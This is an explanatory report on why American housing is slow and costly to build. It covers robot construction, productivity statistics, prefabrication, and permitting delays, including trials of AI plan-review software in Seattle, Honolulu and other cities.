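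He doubts that a three-hour house would ever be economical, even with robots. Spreading the work over a day means only about a tenth as much has to happen at once. It also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a robot can cut each board to fit a slightly crooked wall, whereas crews working in parallel need every piece to match the plan.

At present, when something holds up a house, the workers move to another one, so the delay costs the builder little. A hundred robots on the site would stand idle. Vernon suggests that robot labour might cost a few dollars an hour. At $3 an hour, and assuming an idle robot costs as much as a working one, the crew would cost $7,200 per 24-hour day, compared with about $27 a day in interest on $125,000 of debt. Moving the robots to another site would not avoid the loss, because robots that otherwise work nonstop lose production while they travel.

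A builder in that position would want to get rid of anything that stops the crew, and Vernon expects three things to do so:

- **Inspectors.** A crew that finishes a stage every few hours cannot wait a day for each visit. But if the country still built a million houses a year and each took a day, only about 2,740 would be under construction at any moment, compared with 617,000 now. Cities could station an inspector with every crew or have a small team watch video from the robots. Keeping an inspector at every site around the clock would take about 11,500 people working 40-hour weeks.
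- **Deliveries.** All the materials would need to be at the site on the first morning, with spares in case of breakages or miscounts. Vernon would copy a practice from oil fields, where suppliers leave trailers full of standard parts, charge for what the crew uses and take the trailers away to restock. Special windows and fittings would still need ordering in advance, so a long lead time would delay the start instead of the middle of the build.
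- **Customers' changes.** A buyer who moves a wall at noon can ruin a one-day schedule. Buyers might stay on site all day and pay for any delay they cause. On a fixed-price contract, the builder would need to time every departure from the plan.

Vernon's reasoning depends on the builder choosing to keep such a large crew. Ten robots would finish the same house in about nine days, and an idle day would cost only $720. In a town with slow inspectors, a sensible builder might spread small crews over many houses, as builders do with people now, and each house would take weeks. Cheaper robots would also reduce the cost of an idle day. One-day houses would probably appear first where inspectors already come quickly, and only later, if at all, put pressure on other towns to speed up their inspections.

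The savings in money would be smaller than the savings in time. Construction accounts for about 60 percent of the price of a new house, and labour for half of that. If robots cut labour costs by 80 percent, the price would fall by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 percent.

### Has construction become less productive?

American builders take months over a house, and they do not seem to make up for it by using little labour. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculate that value added per construction worker (the sector's output minus what it buys from other sectors, adjusted for inflation) was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* puts the fall at more than 30 percent. In manufacturing, output per worker rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020. Lack of investment does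 not explain the difference, since construction's stock of equipment and other capital grew slightly faster than the whole economy's.

The measured fall in construction productivity depends heavily on how economists adjust for inflation. They divide spending on construction by an index of construction prices, which rose by 5.47 percent a year after 1970, compared with 3.37 percent for prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index instead, productivity rose almost as fast in construction as in the whole economy. Goolsbee and Syverson do not conclude that the construction index is wrong, because an industry that was becoming less efficient would have to raise its prices faster than others.

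One way to measure productivity in housebuilding is to count houses. Builders completed 2.63 single-family homes per worker a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the years up to 2020. Houses got larger over that period, so the floor area completed per worker rose by 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the whole economy.

Garcia and Molloy (2025), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, started from the suspicion that the official numbers must be too low, since nail guns, ready-made components and design software ought to have saved labour. If houses have improved in ways that the price index misses, such as better insulation, some of the recorded rise in prices is really a rise in quality. They tested this in three ways:

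- They priced houses of a fixed specification, down to the kitchen countertops, using builders' cost data. The cost rose about as fast as the official index, which implies almost no error.
- They looked at measures of quality that the index omits. Better energy efficiency added about 0.2 percentage points a year to the value of houses. Even on the generous assumption that every house was low quality in the 1980s and high quality in the 2010s, unmeasured quality added about 0.6 points.
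- They used a statistical method that estimates the effect of unobserved features from the effect of observed ones. It gave an error of at most 0.8 points a year.

For construction as a whole, they conclude that quality improvements missed by the statistics lower measured productivity growth by no more than half a percentage point a year. Correcting for that would turn the measured decline into near stagnation. Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs makes a larger correction, of 0.7 points, partly because official statistics use house prices to adjust the value of other kinds of building. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study, described in ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data*, is more favourable to builders than either estimate.

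| What the estimate covers | Period | Change in productivity a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All construction, value added per worker | 1970–2020 | about −1% | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Single-family floor area per worker | 1990–2020 | +0.5% | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| All construction, official figures | 1990–2024 | −1.0% | Goldman Sachs |
| All construction, corrected | 1990–2024 | −0.3% | Goldman Sachs |
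| Single-family homes | 1987–2016 | +1.1% | ENR |
| Apartment buildings | 1987–2016 | +3.7% | ENR |

The estimate that productivity in apartment building grew 3.7 percent a year for 29 years is hard to believe. That growth would nearly triple output per worker, yet Goolsbee and Syverson find that the number of apartments completed per worker fell slightly from the early 1990s to 2020. Both could be true only if the average new apartment had become almost three times as good, but apartments have grown only a little in size. For single-family homes, the estimates disagree about whether productivity rose or fell, but none comes near manufacturing's growth of 3 percent a year.

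### Small projects and small firms

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, find that the number of homes built per American construction worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, rose sharply until 1970 and then fell steeply. During the rise, builders put up thousands of nearly identical houses in Levittown and similar suburbs. Vernon recounts in an earlier essay that each worker had one narrow job, such as "White Paint Man", that a site could finish dozens of houses a day, and that each house took under 90 days. The houses cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable ones.

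D'Amico and colleagues blame the end of the boom on local land-use rules. They argue that the rules made large projects harder to get approved, so developers proposed smaller ones. Many small, scattered sites are hard for one company to manage, so building companies stayed small and had few houses over which to spread the cost of a new method. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025) summarizes their evidence. The largest 1 percent of projects contained 37 percent of new homes in 1950–51 but only 24 percent in 2018–19. Firms with more than 500 employees build over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms.

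From these patterns they estimate that American homebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. The causal share could be lower, because firms that are good at building also tend to grow. Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector* (2025) suggests that projects may also be shrinking because many cities ran out of nearly empty land.

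Garcia and Molloy's regional figures fit both explanations. Productivity fell most in places with strict rules, especially those with long waits for permits, but it also did worse where more of the building was near the city centre. American land-use rules also cannot explain the declines abroad. Construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson have figures.

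### Why factories have not taken over

Potter, who worked at a company that tried to build houses in factories, puts more weight on the nature of the work. Manufacturers become efficient by doing the same thing many times. Builders can seldom do this because plots differ in slope, soil and climate, and the roughly 20,000 local authorities that issue permits in the United States have varying requirements.

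Housebuilding volumes are also small. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year but only about a million new single-family homes, in many designs. In many industries, each doubling of the total number produced cuts the labour per unit by a constant fraction. The engineer Theodore Wright measured this reduction at 20 percent for aircraft in 1936, according to *Where are my damn learning curves?*. At that rate, the thousandth copy takes about a ninth of the labour of the first. Few house designs reach a thousand copies. The retailer Sears sold some 70,000 house kits between 1908 and 1940, in nearly 450 designs, according to Scruggs (2026), in *Can prefab housing make a comeback?*. That is an average of about 156 copies per design.

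Transport limits how many houses a factory can spread its costs over. Houses are bulky for their price. Vernon estimates that a Toyota Camry is worth about seven times as much per cubic foot. A house factory can therefore sell only within about a day's drive, and one that makes trailer homes might finish only three a week.

Factory building also adds costs. Builders have to divide the house into parts that fit on a truck, make those parts strong enough to survive the trip and join them on site. Vernon reported in 2021 that trailer homes cost $50 to $60 per square foot, compared with a little over $100 for houses built on site. But trailer homes with better finishes cost about the same as site-built houses once site work was included.

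Finally, materials make up about half the cost of construction, and most are already cheap. Factories make lumber, concrete and wallboard in enormous volumes. Builders would like to replace wallboard, which takes a lot of labour to install, but every alternative so far has cost substantially more.

Vernon adds buyers' dislike of identical houses to this list. Potter finds little evidence for that, and D'Amico and colleagues support him with sales data. Homes from large projects neither gained nor lost value relative to similar homes from small ones. They probably would have lost value if buyers had come to dislike uniformity.

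Projects that use a lot of factory-built components can take 40 to 50 percent less time, mainly because the factory can make the rooms while another crew prepares the ground, according to *Potential Pathways to Scale Innovative Construction Methods in California* (Hawke, Aguilar and Pullen, 2026). On some three- and four-storey apartment buildings, the method has also cut costs by up to 20 percent. Yet it accounts for less than 5 percent of new homes in California. Nationally, factory-made housing has fallen from about a third of new homes at its peak in the 1960s to 5 percent, according to Goldman Sachs.

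Part of the problem is regulatory. California inspects modules in the factory, but builders told Hawke and colleagues that local inspectors sometimes recheck the same work and have had some finished walls reopened. Factories are also a financial risk. A conventional builder can stop hiring subcontractors when the housing market falls, but a factory owner still has to pay for the factory. Potter's former employer, Katerra, raised more than $2 billion to build in factories and went bankrupt, as The CMI Group recounts.

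Sweden's experience makes it harder to blame American rules alone. Swedish factories reportedly make more than 80 percent of the country's single-family homes, but in *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?*, Potter sees little evidence that this has made the homes cheaper to build. He thinks the case for savings on apartments is somewhat better.

### What construction robots could do by late 2026

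The robots with published output each do a single job. Dusty Robotics' machines print a building's floor plan at full size on its bare floor, so that crews know where to put the walls. By April 2026, they had printed 300 million square feet, according to Bricks & Bytes' *Daily Blueprint* (2026). The machines are in commercial use, but that total is only about an eighth of the floor area of one year's new American single-family homes, and marking out the floor is a small part of building a house.

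Bricklaying machines are further behind. The Australian company FBR spent more than a decade on Hadrian X, a truck-mounted robotic arm, and told investors that it would lay 1,000 bricks an hour. *Three Startups Built Robots That Lay 1,000 Bricks an Hour* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the robot finished the walls of its first American house in September 2024 but took considerably longer than its promotional videos suggested. It also reports that only 19 percent of new homes use any brick. Even a perfect bricklaying robot would leave the plumbing, wiring, roof and finishes to people. Even framing, the most expensive stage, is only about 15 percent of the cost of a house.

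Foundamental's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) warns of a large gap between what robot makers have shown and what they have proved. Foundamental invests in construction technology and has little reason to understate its prospects, which gives the warning some credibility. Investors are still funding the technology, but in modest amounts. In July 2026, Fortune's *Home construction* page featured a founder betting $32 million on construction robots, less than a sixtieth of what Katerra raised.

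AI has also made only limited progress in running building companies. In April 2026, Suffolk, a large American contractor, was still concentrating on cleaning and connecting its data before attempting anything more ambitious. Software could help reduce plenty of wasted time and effort. According to an industry survey in Green Builder Media's *Tech Brings Us Closer to Lower Cost, Higher Performance Homes*, looking for information takes up 18 percent of project time, and redoing faulty work wastes up to another 28 percent of effort.

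Single-purpose robots leave most of Potter's obstacles in place, because a machine that lays one kind of block has to build many similar walls to pay for itself. A general-purpose robot of the kind Vernon imagines would get around several of them and remove much of the reason to build houses in factories. It could adapt to a sloping plot as a carpenter does, so varied sites would matter less. A manufacturer could mass-produce millions of identical robots even if every house the robots built were different. Because the robots would work on site, nobody would have to ship finished rooms or strengthen them for the journey.

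Even if labour were free, materials would keep construction at about half its current cost, unless robots also made lumber and concrete cheaper to produce and deliver. The 20,000 permitting authorities would also remain. A robot could learn every local building code in the country, but builders would still need the local office to approve their plans.

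## How much time do permits take, and can AI shorten them?

An apartment building with 20 homes takes about 4.6 years from permit application to completion in cities such as Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco, and about two years in Raleigh, Orlando or Phoenix. D'Amico, Soltas and Wang estimated these times in *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (2026), using permit records from 60 American cities and adjusting for differences between projects. They attribute 30 to 43 percent of the gap between the slowest and fastest cities to the wait for a permit. The rest comes from differences in construction time, and cities that are slow to approve projects also tend to be slow to complete them.

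The Census figure of 8.8 months for an average house excludes the wait for a permit, which has also grown. D'Amico, Soltas and Wang found that this wait roughly doubled between 2000 and 2023. The chance that a standard apartment project would be approved within six months fell from 71 percent in 2000 to 44 percent in 2025. Waits have shortened somewhat since 2023 but are still much longer than in 2000, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow to Permit, Slow to Build*. Office computers and software improved greatly over those years, so better technology does not guarantee faster approval.

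### What happens during the wait

Software can speed up the processing part of permitting, such as reading drawings and checking them against rules. The rest of the time goes to people deciding what they want or arguing about it.

| Legal pause | What takes the time | What software could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning decision | Negotiation, hearings and votes | Preparing the application |
| Environmental review | Studies, public comment and disputes | Writing the documents |
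| Plan check | Queues and repeated corrections | Most of it, where the rules are clear |
| Inspection during the build | Waiting for a visit | Booking, and some visits by video |
| Appeal or lawsuit | Waiting for a hearing, then arguing the case | Legal research and drafting |

A zoning decision settles what an owner may build on a plot. In Los Angeles, the planning department reviews any project that has 50 or more homes or asks for an exception to the zoning rules. About three-quarters of projects with 20 to 49 homes also go through this review, according to *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026). Officials use their judgement as well as written standards. In the most expensive North American cities, the written rules are only a starting point for negotiation between the city and the developer, according to the Maxwell School's *How Approval Processes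 Drive Up Housing Costs in Major Cities*. In Massachusetts, officials' discretion over permits can hold up even homes that comply with the zoning rules, according to Boston Indicators' *Delayed by Design* (2026). An AI program can draft a proposal for a six-storey building in minutes, but the neighbours may still object to the height.

Environmental review often runs alongside the zoning decision. About three in four Los Angeles developments with five or more homes go through some form of it under state law. Opponents appeal about one in five of those reviews, so appeals affect roughly 15 percent of all such developments. Planning decisions can also be appealed to commissions of political appointees, who hold public hearings. Surveys of California planners suggest that developers often abandon projects at one of these stages, so review can prevent homes from being built as well as delay them.

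The plan check is more mechanical. Officials compare the drawings with the building code and have to approve a design that complies. Inspections during the build are similar, and the visits are short, but how much time they add overall is hard to measure. Common Sense Institute's *Building Faster Building Smarter* reviewed 100,000 Arizona permit applications and found that permitting, development and final inspection took more than 300 days on average, but it does not separate the time taken by inspectors from the time taken by builders.

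### What developers pay to skip the wait

In Los Angeles, some landowners take a building plan through every approval and then sell the land with the permits. The buyer can start work at once but has to keep to the approved plan. The extra price of such land measures what the wait costs developers.

Soltas and Gruber collected property listings in Los Angeles County from 1995 to 2024, covering 95,724 plots. They used a language model to work out from the estate agents' descriptions whether each plot had its permits. When people checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model on 92 percent of the listings it had marked as fully approved.

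Soltas and Gruber used plots that owners had listed more than once, because approved land might cost more simply for being in better places. About 5 percent of plots in their data appeared both with and without permits. They compared the change in price when a plot gained its permits with the change in price of plots that remained without them. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a plot, such as its slope or view. Developers paid 50 percent more for vacant land with permits, or $48 per square foot.

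Preparation costs and permit fees account for less than a third of that premium, even if the buyer repays them in full. Architects, engineers and other preparation cost about 12.6 percent of the value of the raw land, and permit fees due before approval add about 1.2 percent.

Projects that already have permits when the developer buys the site also tend to be completed sooner. Soltas and Gruber estimate that 35 percent of projects without permits would be complete four years after the purchase, and that having permits raises this share by 10 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on price because they could not use repeat listings. They instead compared similar projects with and without permits at the time of purchase, which may have differed in ways the data do not show. The estimated gain in projects completed within three years persisted when they changed which characteristics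 they adjusted for, but their estimates of whether a project was ever completed depended more on that choice.

The premium may also be higher than on an ordinary plot. Investors who specialize in getting permits and reselling the land make 70 to 80 percent of these sales, and they probably choose land where a permit adds a lot of value. Soltas and Gruber calculate that, on average across the city, permitting explains about a third of the gap between home prices and construction costs. Instant permits would therefore leave most of that gap, including the part due to zoning limits on how much anyone may build.

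### What a shorter approval would change

Gabriel and Kung (2023), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, followed all 2,677 apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022, which contained about 120,000 homes. They count approval time from the first planning or permit application until the city issues the building permit. They count all the time after that as construction, though it may include further checks.

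One of their examples is Florence Towne, a block of 51 affordable homes in South Los Angeles. The planning department took 119 days to approve it. About three weeks later, the developer applied for a building permit, which took another 323 days. Construction then took 1,260 days. The building permit took almost three times as long as the planning approval, although it involves less discretion.

A later version of the study, which the campaign group California YIMBY summarizes in California YIMBY's *So Many Forms, So Few Homes*, gives an average of 3.9 years for a completed project, with approval taking 37 percent of it. For a round four years, approval takes

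0.37 × 4 ≈ 1.5 years.

Eliminating approval time would leave about two and a half years of construction, making the whole process 1.59 times as fast. Cutting approval time by a quarter would save about four and a half months, and the whole process would still take more than three and a half years.

Gabriel and Kung simulated cutting approval times by a quarter. In the version of their study published in the *Journal of Urban Economics* in August 2026, this raises housing production by almost 24 percent, according to Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. In the version California YIMBY describes, the increase is 24.6 percent, with 13.5 points from finishing existing projects sooner and the other 11 from new projects that become worth starting.

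Finishing existing projects sooner raises completions only temporarily. If developers start the same number of homes each year, yearly completions eventually return to their old level. Any lasting increase has to come from new projects, and this gain is less certain because it depends on how developers respond to a shorter and more predictable wait. The estimated total gain rose from 26 percent in the 2023 version to 33 percent in Gabriel and Kung (2024), then fell to its present level.

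Among the stages of approval in the study, a full environmental impact report is associated with 473 extra days and a review by the City Planning Commission with 189. Most projects need neither, so the routine stages matter more for the city as a whole. In the simulations, a 60-day limit on plan checks for every project would raise production by 32.8 percent, compared with 9.2 percent from ending discretionary review for projects with fewer than 200 homes. This suggests that AI could help, and it counts against Dourado's view that the main obstacles are political. But the simulations cover only one city, and a 60-day limit is a legal change that software alone might not achieve.

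### Trials of AI plan checking

Seattle has published one of the most detailed accounts of what such software can do. Between March and October 2025, the city tested CivCheck, a program that converts applications into structured data and compares them with the city's requirements. Applicants would use it before submitting their plans, and city staff would still review everything. The test covered small projects such as houses and townhouses, which follow a simpler code than large buildings.

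In the first part of the test, CivCheck looked for missing or incomplete documents in 29 old applications. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, staff had originally recorded 90 reasons for sending those applications back. CivCheck's settings covered 55 of those reasons, and it found 48 of the 55, which gives the reported accuracy of 87 percent. It found 53 percent of all 90. It also asked for a land survey in four cases where staff had used their discretion to waive one. One of those plots had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

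The second part tested whether designs complied with the zoning and building codes. CivCheck made 1,262 checks on 57 applications, and its results matched the reviewers' decisions 92 percent of the time. The city counted a reviewer's silence as agreement, which may overstate the match rate. In 6.4 percent of checks, CivCheck passed something that a reviewer wanted corrected. That is about 81 missed corrections, or 1.4 per application, counting only the rules CivCheck was set up to check.

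A missed correction can add about a month to a permit, because staff send the application back and it goes through another review cycle. An applicant who fixes nine errors out of ten may still need another cycle for the tenth. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* concludes that coverage, the share of all possible corrections that the program can find, matters as much as accuracy.

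Seattle modelled how much time the program would have saved on past applications, but did not measure actual savings. It assumed that applicants would fix every error the program found. In one scenario the program works as tested, and in the other it covers enough rules to remove whole cycles.

| Stage | Actual | Program as tested | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass the completeness check | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
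| Average completeness cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median correction cycles in plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

Plan review improves less because about six teams work on each application at the same time. If the drainage team takes longest, a faster zoning check doesn't bring the permit any sooner. The slowest team can also change from one review cycle to the next.

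Adding the two medians gives a rough total of 215 days. The program as tested would cut this to 175 days, and wider coverage would cut it to 125. If the house then took the national average of 8.8 months from permit to completion, the whole process would be about 8 percent shorter with the program as tested and about 19 percent shorter with wider coverage.

Seattle has not adopted CivCheck for general use. The city recommends a further trial with real applicants, limited to checking whether applications are complete, because many code requirements are too complex or ambiguous to automate. The 2026 budget includes money for that trial, but a permanent system would need more funding. Some gains did not require AI. After city data showed that 1 percent of applications passed their first drainage review, the drainage team improved its guides and procedures, and the share rose to more than 20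 percent, according to the city's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process*.

Data from Honolulu come closer to measuring AI's effect on total permit time. The median wait for a new building permit fell by 40 percent in a year, to 2.5 months, according to a newspaper review that Stateline cites. The city had introduced CivCheck but also replaced its whole permitting system, so the fall does not show how much AI contributed. Officials and the company report a drop from 73 days to 32.5 for applications that went through CivCheck. Careful applicants may have been more likely to use the program, which would make its effect look larger than it was.

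Other cities are at an earlier stage. Los Angeles introduced software from the Australian company Archistar in 2025 to check plans for rebuilding homes destroyed in that January's wildfires, and Austin has tried it on residential plans. In March 2026, Denver approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million for an AI plan-review system. The city accepts only 37 percent of applications in the first round of review and wants to raise that to 80 percent.

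Faster checking could shorten waits by more than the time it saves on each application. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average wait is

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the time a reviewer spends on each application and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. A reviewer who spends one day on each application and is busy 90 percent of the time has a queue of nine days. If software cuts the work to 0.8 days, the reviewer is busy only 72 percent of the time and the queue falls to about two days. But if AI also makes applications cheaper to prepare, and a quarter more arrive, the reviewer is again busy 90 percent of the time and the queue returns to 7.2 days.

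Software for city staff also doesn't shorten the time an application spends with the applicant. Honolulu's permitting director told Stateline that applicants account for at least half of the process. AI could help them too, by redrawing overnight a plan that would otherwise spend two weeks with a busy architect. The largest savings would probably come if both city staff and applicants used AI, so that an application could go through several rounds of correction in a day.

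### Lawsuits and large infrastructure

A power line, railway or highway in the United States may have to comply with several federal laws on the environment and historic sites, and opponents can challenge its approval in court. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that federal permitting slows infrastructure substantially. Bagley thinks most of the burden comes from how agencies and developers guard against losing lawsuits. They write longer studies, allow extra time and avoid projects that are likely to end up in court.

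The threat of lawsuits limits how much time AI can save by writing environmental studies faster. An AI system might produce a thousand-page study in an afternoon, but if the study is that long so that it will hold up in court, the agency may use the time saved to write an even longer one. Opponents can also use AI to find errors in the study and draft their case. Courts might use it to decide cases faster, but judges and legislators would have to accept a different way of hearing them.

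Bagley cautions that the effect of permitting is hard to measure. Boston's Big Dig, a large road-tunnel project, took almost a decade longer than planned and cost several times as much, but projects differ in too many ways to tell from such an overrun how much permitting contributed. Records of completed projects also leave out those that nobody proposed because approval looked too difficult. Without the federal laws, officials might still do many of the same studies, by choice or because other laws require them.

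### Permits without buildings

In Los Angeles, projects with permits often take years to finish. Together, Soltas and Gruber's estimates imply that about 45 percent of projects with ready permits are complete four years after the developer buys the site, although all of them could have started construction on the first day. Some of the unfinished projects are large, but construction alone rarely explains a delay of more than four years.

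High costs explain part of the decline in apartment construction in Los Angeles. CoStar's *Decades of slow apartment construction* (2025) reports that brokers and developers blame high interest rates, rising insurance costs and the city's "mansion tax", a tax on expensive property sales that also applies to apartment buildings. Pacific Research Institute's *LA apartment builders pull back as bureaucracy, taxes take toll* quotes figures showing that fewer than 19,000 apartments were under construction in the third quarter of 2025, 30 percent fewer than three years earlier. A faster plan check doesn't help a developer who has a permit but no loan.

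But the two obstacles are connected. The same article, from a group that campaigns against regulation, describes investors moving money to cities with more predictable rules. Of the completed projects Gabriel and Kung studied, a quarter took less than 2.6 years and another quarter took more than 4.8, a range that makes it hard for lenders to plan. More predictable approval might bring some of the money back, even if it were no faster.

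Owners may also have good reasons to wait, a point made about Canadian development sites in slides from IMFG (2024), a municipal finance institute at the University of Toronto. Suppose an owner with a permit who builds now has an even chance of gaining $2.4 million or losing $400,000, depending on the housing market. The expected profit is $1 million. If the owner can wait a year and build only if the market turns out well, the expected profit is half of $2.4 million, or $1.2 million. At 8 percent interest, that is worth about $1.11 million today, which is still more than the expected profit from building now.

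Faster approval does not remove this reason for delay, but faster construction would weaken it, because an owner who can finish in a month faces less risk that prices will change before the building is done. IMFG also points out that planning rules can make owners more willing to build by showing what is likely to go up nearby, while frequent changes to the rules add uncertainty. A city that revises its approval system every year to reduce delays could therefore cause some of them.

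### Would fast building force faster approval?

Vernon expects robot builders to put pressure on slow inspectors, and the same argument applies to permits. In the four-year apartment project, approval takes 37 percent of the time. If robots cut construction from two and a half years to three months, approval would take about 86 percent of the shortened project. The cause of the delay would be obvious to everyone involved, and each month of it would leave expensive machines idle or send them to another city.

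Recent reforms show that governments respond to pressure, though so far the pressure has come from high housing costs rather than fast building. In a survey of about 140 building and planning professionals in the International Code Council's *Building Permitting and Zoning* (2025), more than 80 percent said their community had pursued zoning, land-use or permitting reforms in the previous five years. Los Angeles has turned a temporary order that speeds up approval of affordable apartments into permanent law, and San Diego, Seattle, Boston and Chicago have introduced their own fast-track measures, according to CoStar News' *Order speeding apartment development in Los Angeles becomes law*. Congress has created a $200 million-a-year fund for local efforts to speed up permits, Stateline reports.

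Some states set deadlines for permit decisions, known as shot clocks. Minnesota gives local governments 60 days to decide on many land-use applications, which can be extended by another 60. If they miss the deadline, the application is automatically approved. Florida allows 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and then 120 days to act on it, or 180 if it needs a public hearing, according to the Housing Affordability Institute's *Permit Shot Clock*. Automatic approval gives officials a strong reason to decide on time, but they can also meet the deadline by rejecting the application. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Time's up* supports shot clocks but warns of this risk and acknowledges that evidence on how well they work is limited.

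AI and permit deadlines could work well together. A city with too few reviewers may reject applications to avoid missing a deadline, but with good software it could check them properly in time. The combination would help less with zoning disputes, because a deadline makes the vote happen sooner but does not change how people want to vote.

Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles, has reformed its approvals, yet projects there still take more than six years, according to a RAND study described in *Santa Monica Housing Approvals Reformed, But Construction Still Slow* (Hall, 2026). This may be partly a lag, since a six-year project that finishes in 2026 began under the old rules. The city is still adding reforms. In November 2026, its council voted 6–1 to give the planning commission 90 days to make recommendations on zoning changes (Hall, 2026, *Santa Monica Speeds Up Zoning Process With Planning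 Commission Deadline*).

Other cities resist new housing. *Los Angeles Opted Out of Housing Fix* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Business Journal, reports that the city opted out of California's SB 79, which allows more homes near public transport and took effect in July 2026. Future residents of new homes often live elsewhere and cannot vote in the city that decides, while those who object usually can. Faster construction does not change who can vote, and it might make existing residents more cautious if a street could change in a month.

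The longer record also suggests that cities respond slowly to high housing costs. D'Amico, Soltas and Wang found that one extra year of permitting time for apartments is associated with 39 percent higher rents. Attractive cities may have both high rents and strict rules for other reasons, but permitting times would not have doubled over 23 years if expensive housing quickly forced cities to approve more of it.

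Fast builders could start in places like Raleigh and Phoenix, where a 20-unit building already takes less than half as long as in Los Angeles. People and employers might then move there for the cheaper homes. This competition between cities would let construction speed up in part of the country within a few years, even if the most expensive cities took decades to reform.

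## How long does a new building technology take to win its first contracts?

Three companies that set out in the 2010s to change homebuilding took from two years to more than five to reach their first ordinary paying customers. Only one, the prefabricator Katerra, went on to sell in large volume, and it went bankrupt about six years after it was founded. Even a method that could build a house in a day would probably take years to be used on many houses, unless something shortened the time from prototype to routine orders.

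### From prototype to routine order

Before builders order a new method routinely, its seller usually has to satisfy several groups of people.

| Step | Who decides | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | A testing company | Tests of strength and resistance to fire and weather, with repeats after a redesign |
| Evaluation report | A specialist reviewer | Comparing the test results with the building code |
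| Code acceptance | Local officials and the committees that write model codes | One-off approvals, or waiting for a new edition |
| Insurance and loans | Insurers and lenders | Judging a risk with no record of claims or sales |
| First contract | A buyer willing to bear the risk | Finding that buyer and agreeing who pays if the method fails |
| Reference project | The builder | Construction, then seeing how the building holds up |
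| Repeat orders | Other buyers | Site visits, negotiation and training crews |

Most new building systems need a lot of testing at a major laboratory before American building professionals will specify them, according to Potter. An evaluation report lists the uses for which the product meets the building code, so a local official does not have to interpret the test results.

Insurers usually set their prices from past claims, and a mortgage lender wants to know what a house would sell for if the owner stopped paying. For the first house of its kind, there are no past claims and no sales of similar houses nearby, so the first buyer may have to pay more for insurance and make a larger down payment.

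### Waiting for the code

Many American building codes are prescriptive, meaning they specify how to build something rather than how well it must perform. A new method often doesn't fit the specification, and changing the code is slow. The organizations that write model codes, the templates for state and local law, revise them only every three or five years, and supporters of a new provision may have to campaign for years to get it included. Provisions for tall buildings made from large timber beams, columns and floors took more than a decade to enter the model code.

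States then adopt new editions at their own pace. When Potter wrote in September 2025, the latest edition of the International Building Code was from 2024, but some states still used the 2012 and 2015 editions. If a provision took ten years to enter the model code and nine more to reach a slow state, it would become law there 19 years after the campaign for it began.

Inventors don't always have to wait that long, because local officials can usually approve an alternative that performs as well as the standard method. But the inventor may have to make the case again in each place. Los Angeles County's first approved 3D-printed house finished printing only in September 2026 (Quirke, 2026, *Los Angeles County approves first printed home*), eight years after another American city permitted one. Some of that gap may be due to a lack of applicants rather than reluctant officials.

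People who would lose work may also oppose a change. Plumbers' unions have lobbied against rules that allow PEX, a flexible plastic pipe, in place of copper, because people who aren't plumbers can install it more easily. There were also good reasons to be careful with plastic pipe. From the late 1970s, builders put an earlier plastic, polybutylene, into millions of American homes. The pipes met the codes, but chlorine in the water made them brittle, and many failed years later inside finished walls. In 1995 manufacturers agreed to a settlement of nearly $1 billion.

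### Why builders prefer methods they know

When a new method fails, the builder usually pays to fix it. In *Overcoming Barriers to Innovation in the Home Building Industry*, a study for the US housing department, Boland, Minster and colleagues (2022) found that builders were still reluctant to take on the extra risk of trying something new. A 2005 study for the department had found the same.

The possible loss from using a new building technology is often much larger than the possible gain. Potter argues, in a passage that ConstructConnect quotes, that each task on a site can affect every other part of the project. A thicker wall, for example, changes the window frames and the wiring, and the electrician may never have seen one before. The Toronto developer Donnelly, summarizing Potter's work in *Construction is right-skewed and fat tailed*, explains that projects are therefore much more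 likely to run over budget than under, and that the overruns can be very large.

Suppose a new type of wall saves $6,000 on nine houses out of ten and adds $40,000 to the cost of the tenth. The average gain per house is

0.9 × $6,000 − 0.1 × $40,000 = $1,400.

A builder who puts up five houses a year would gain $7,000 on average by switching. But there is a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the five goes wrong, in which case the builder loses at least $16,000 that year. A company that builds 1,000 houses would gain $1.4 million on average and is very unlikely to lose money, as long as the failures are independent. If they all come from one design flaw, as with polybutylene, the large company could lose far more than the small one.

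This may help explain why Boland and colleagues find that larger firms have the advantage in adopting new methods. But large firms are not always interested in them, and one article they review, about the large builder Pulte, recommends that innovators focus on small and medium-sized firms instead.

Contracts can also discourage new ideas. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a contractor that finds a way to save a lot of money usually ends up with a smaller project budget and less profit. Many contractors also have little money to experiment with. The CBI, a British business group, reported that the country's largest construction firms were losing money on average and that construction routinely had more insolvencies than any other sector.

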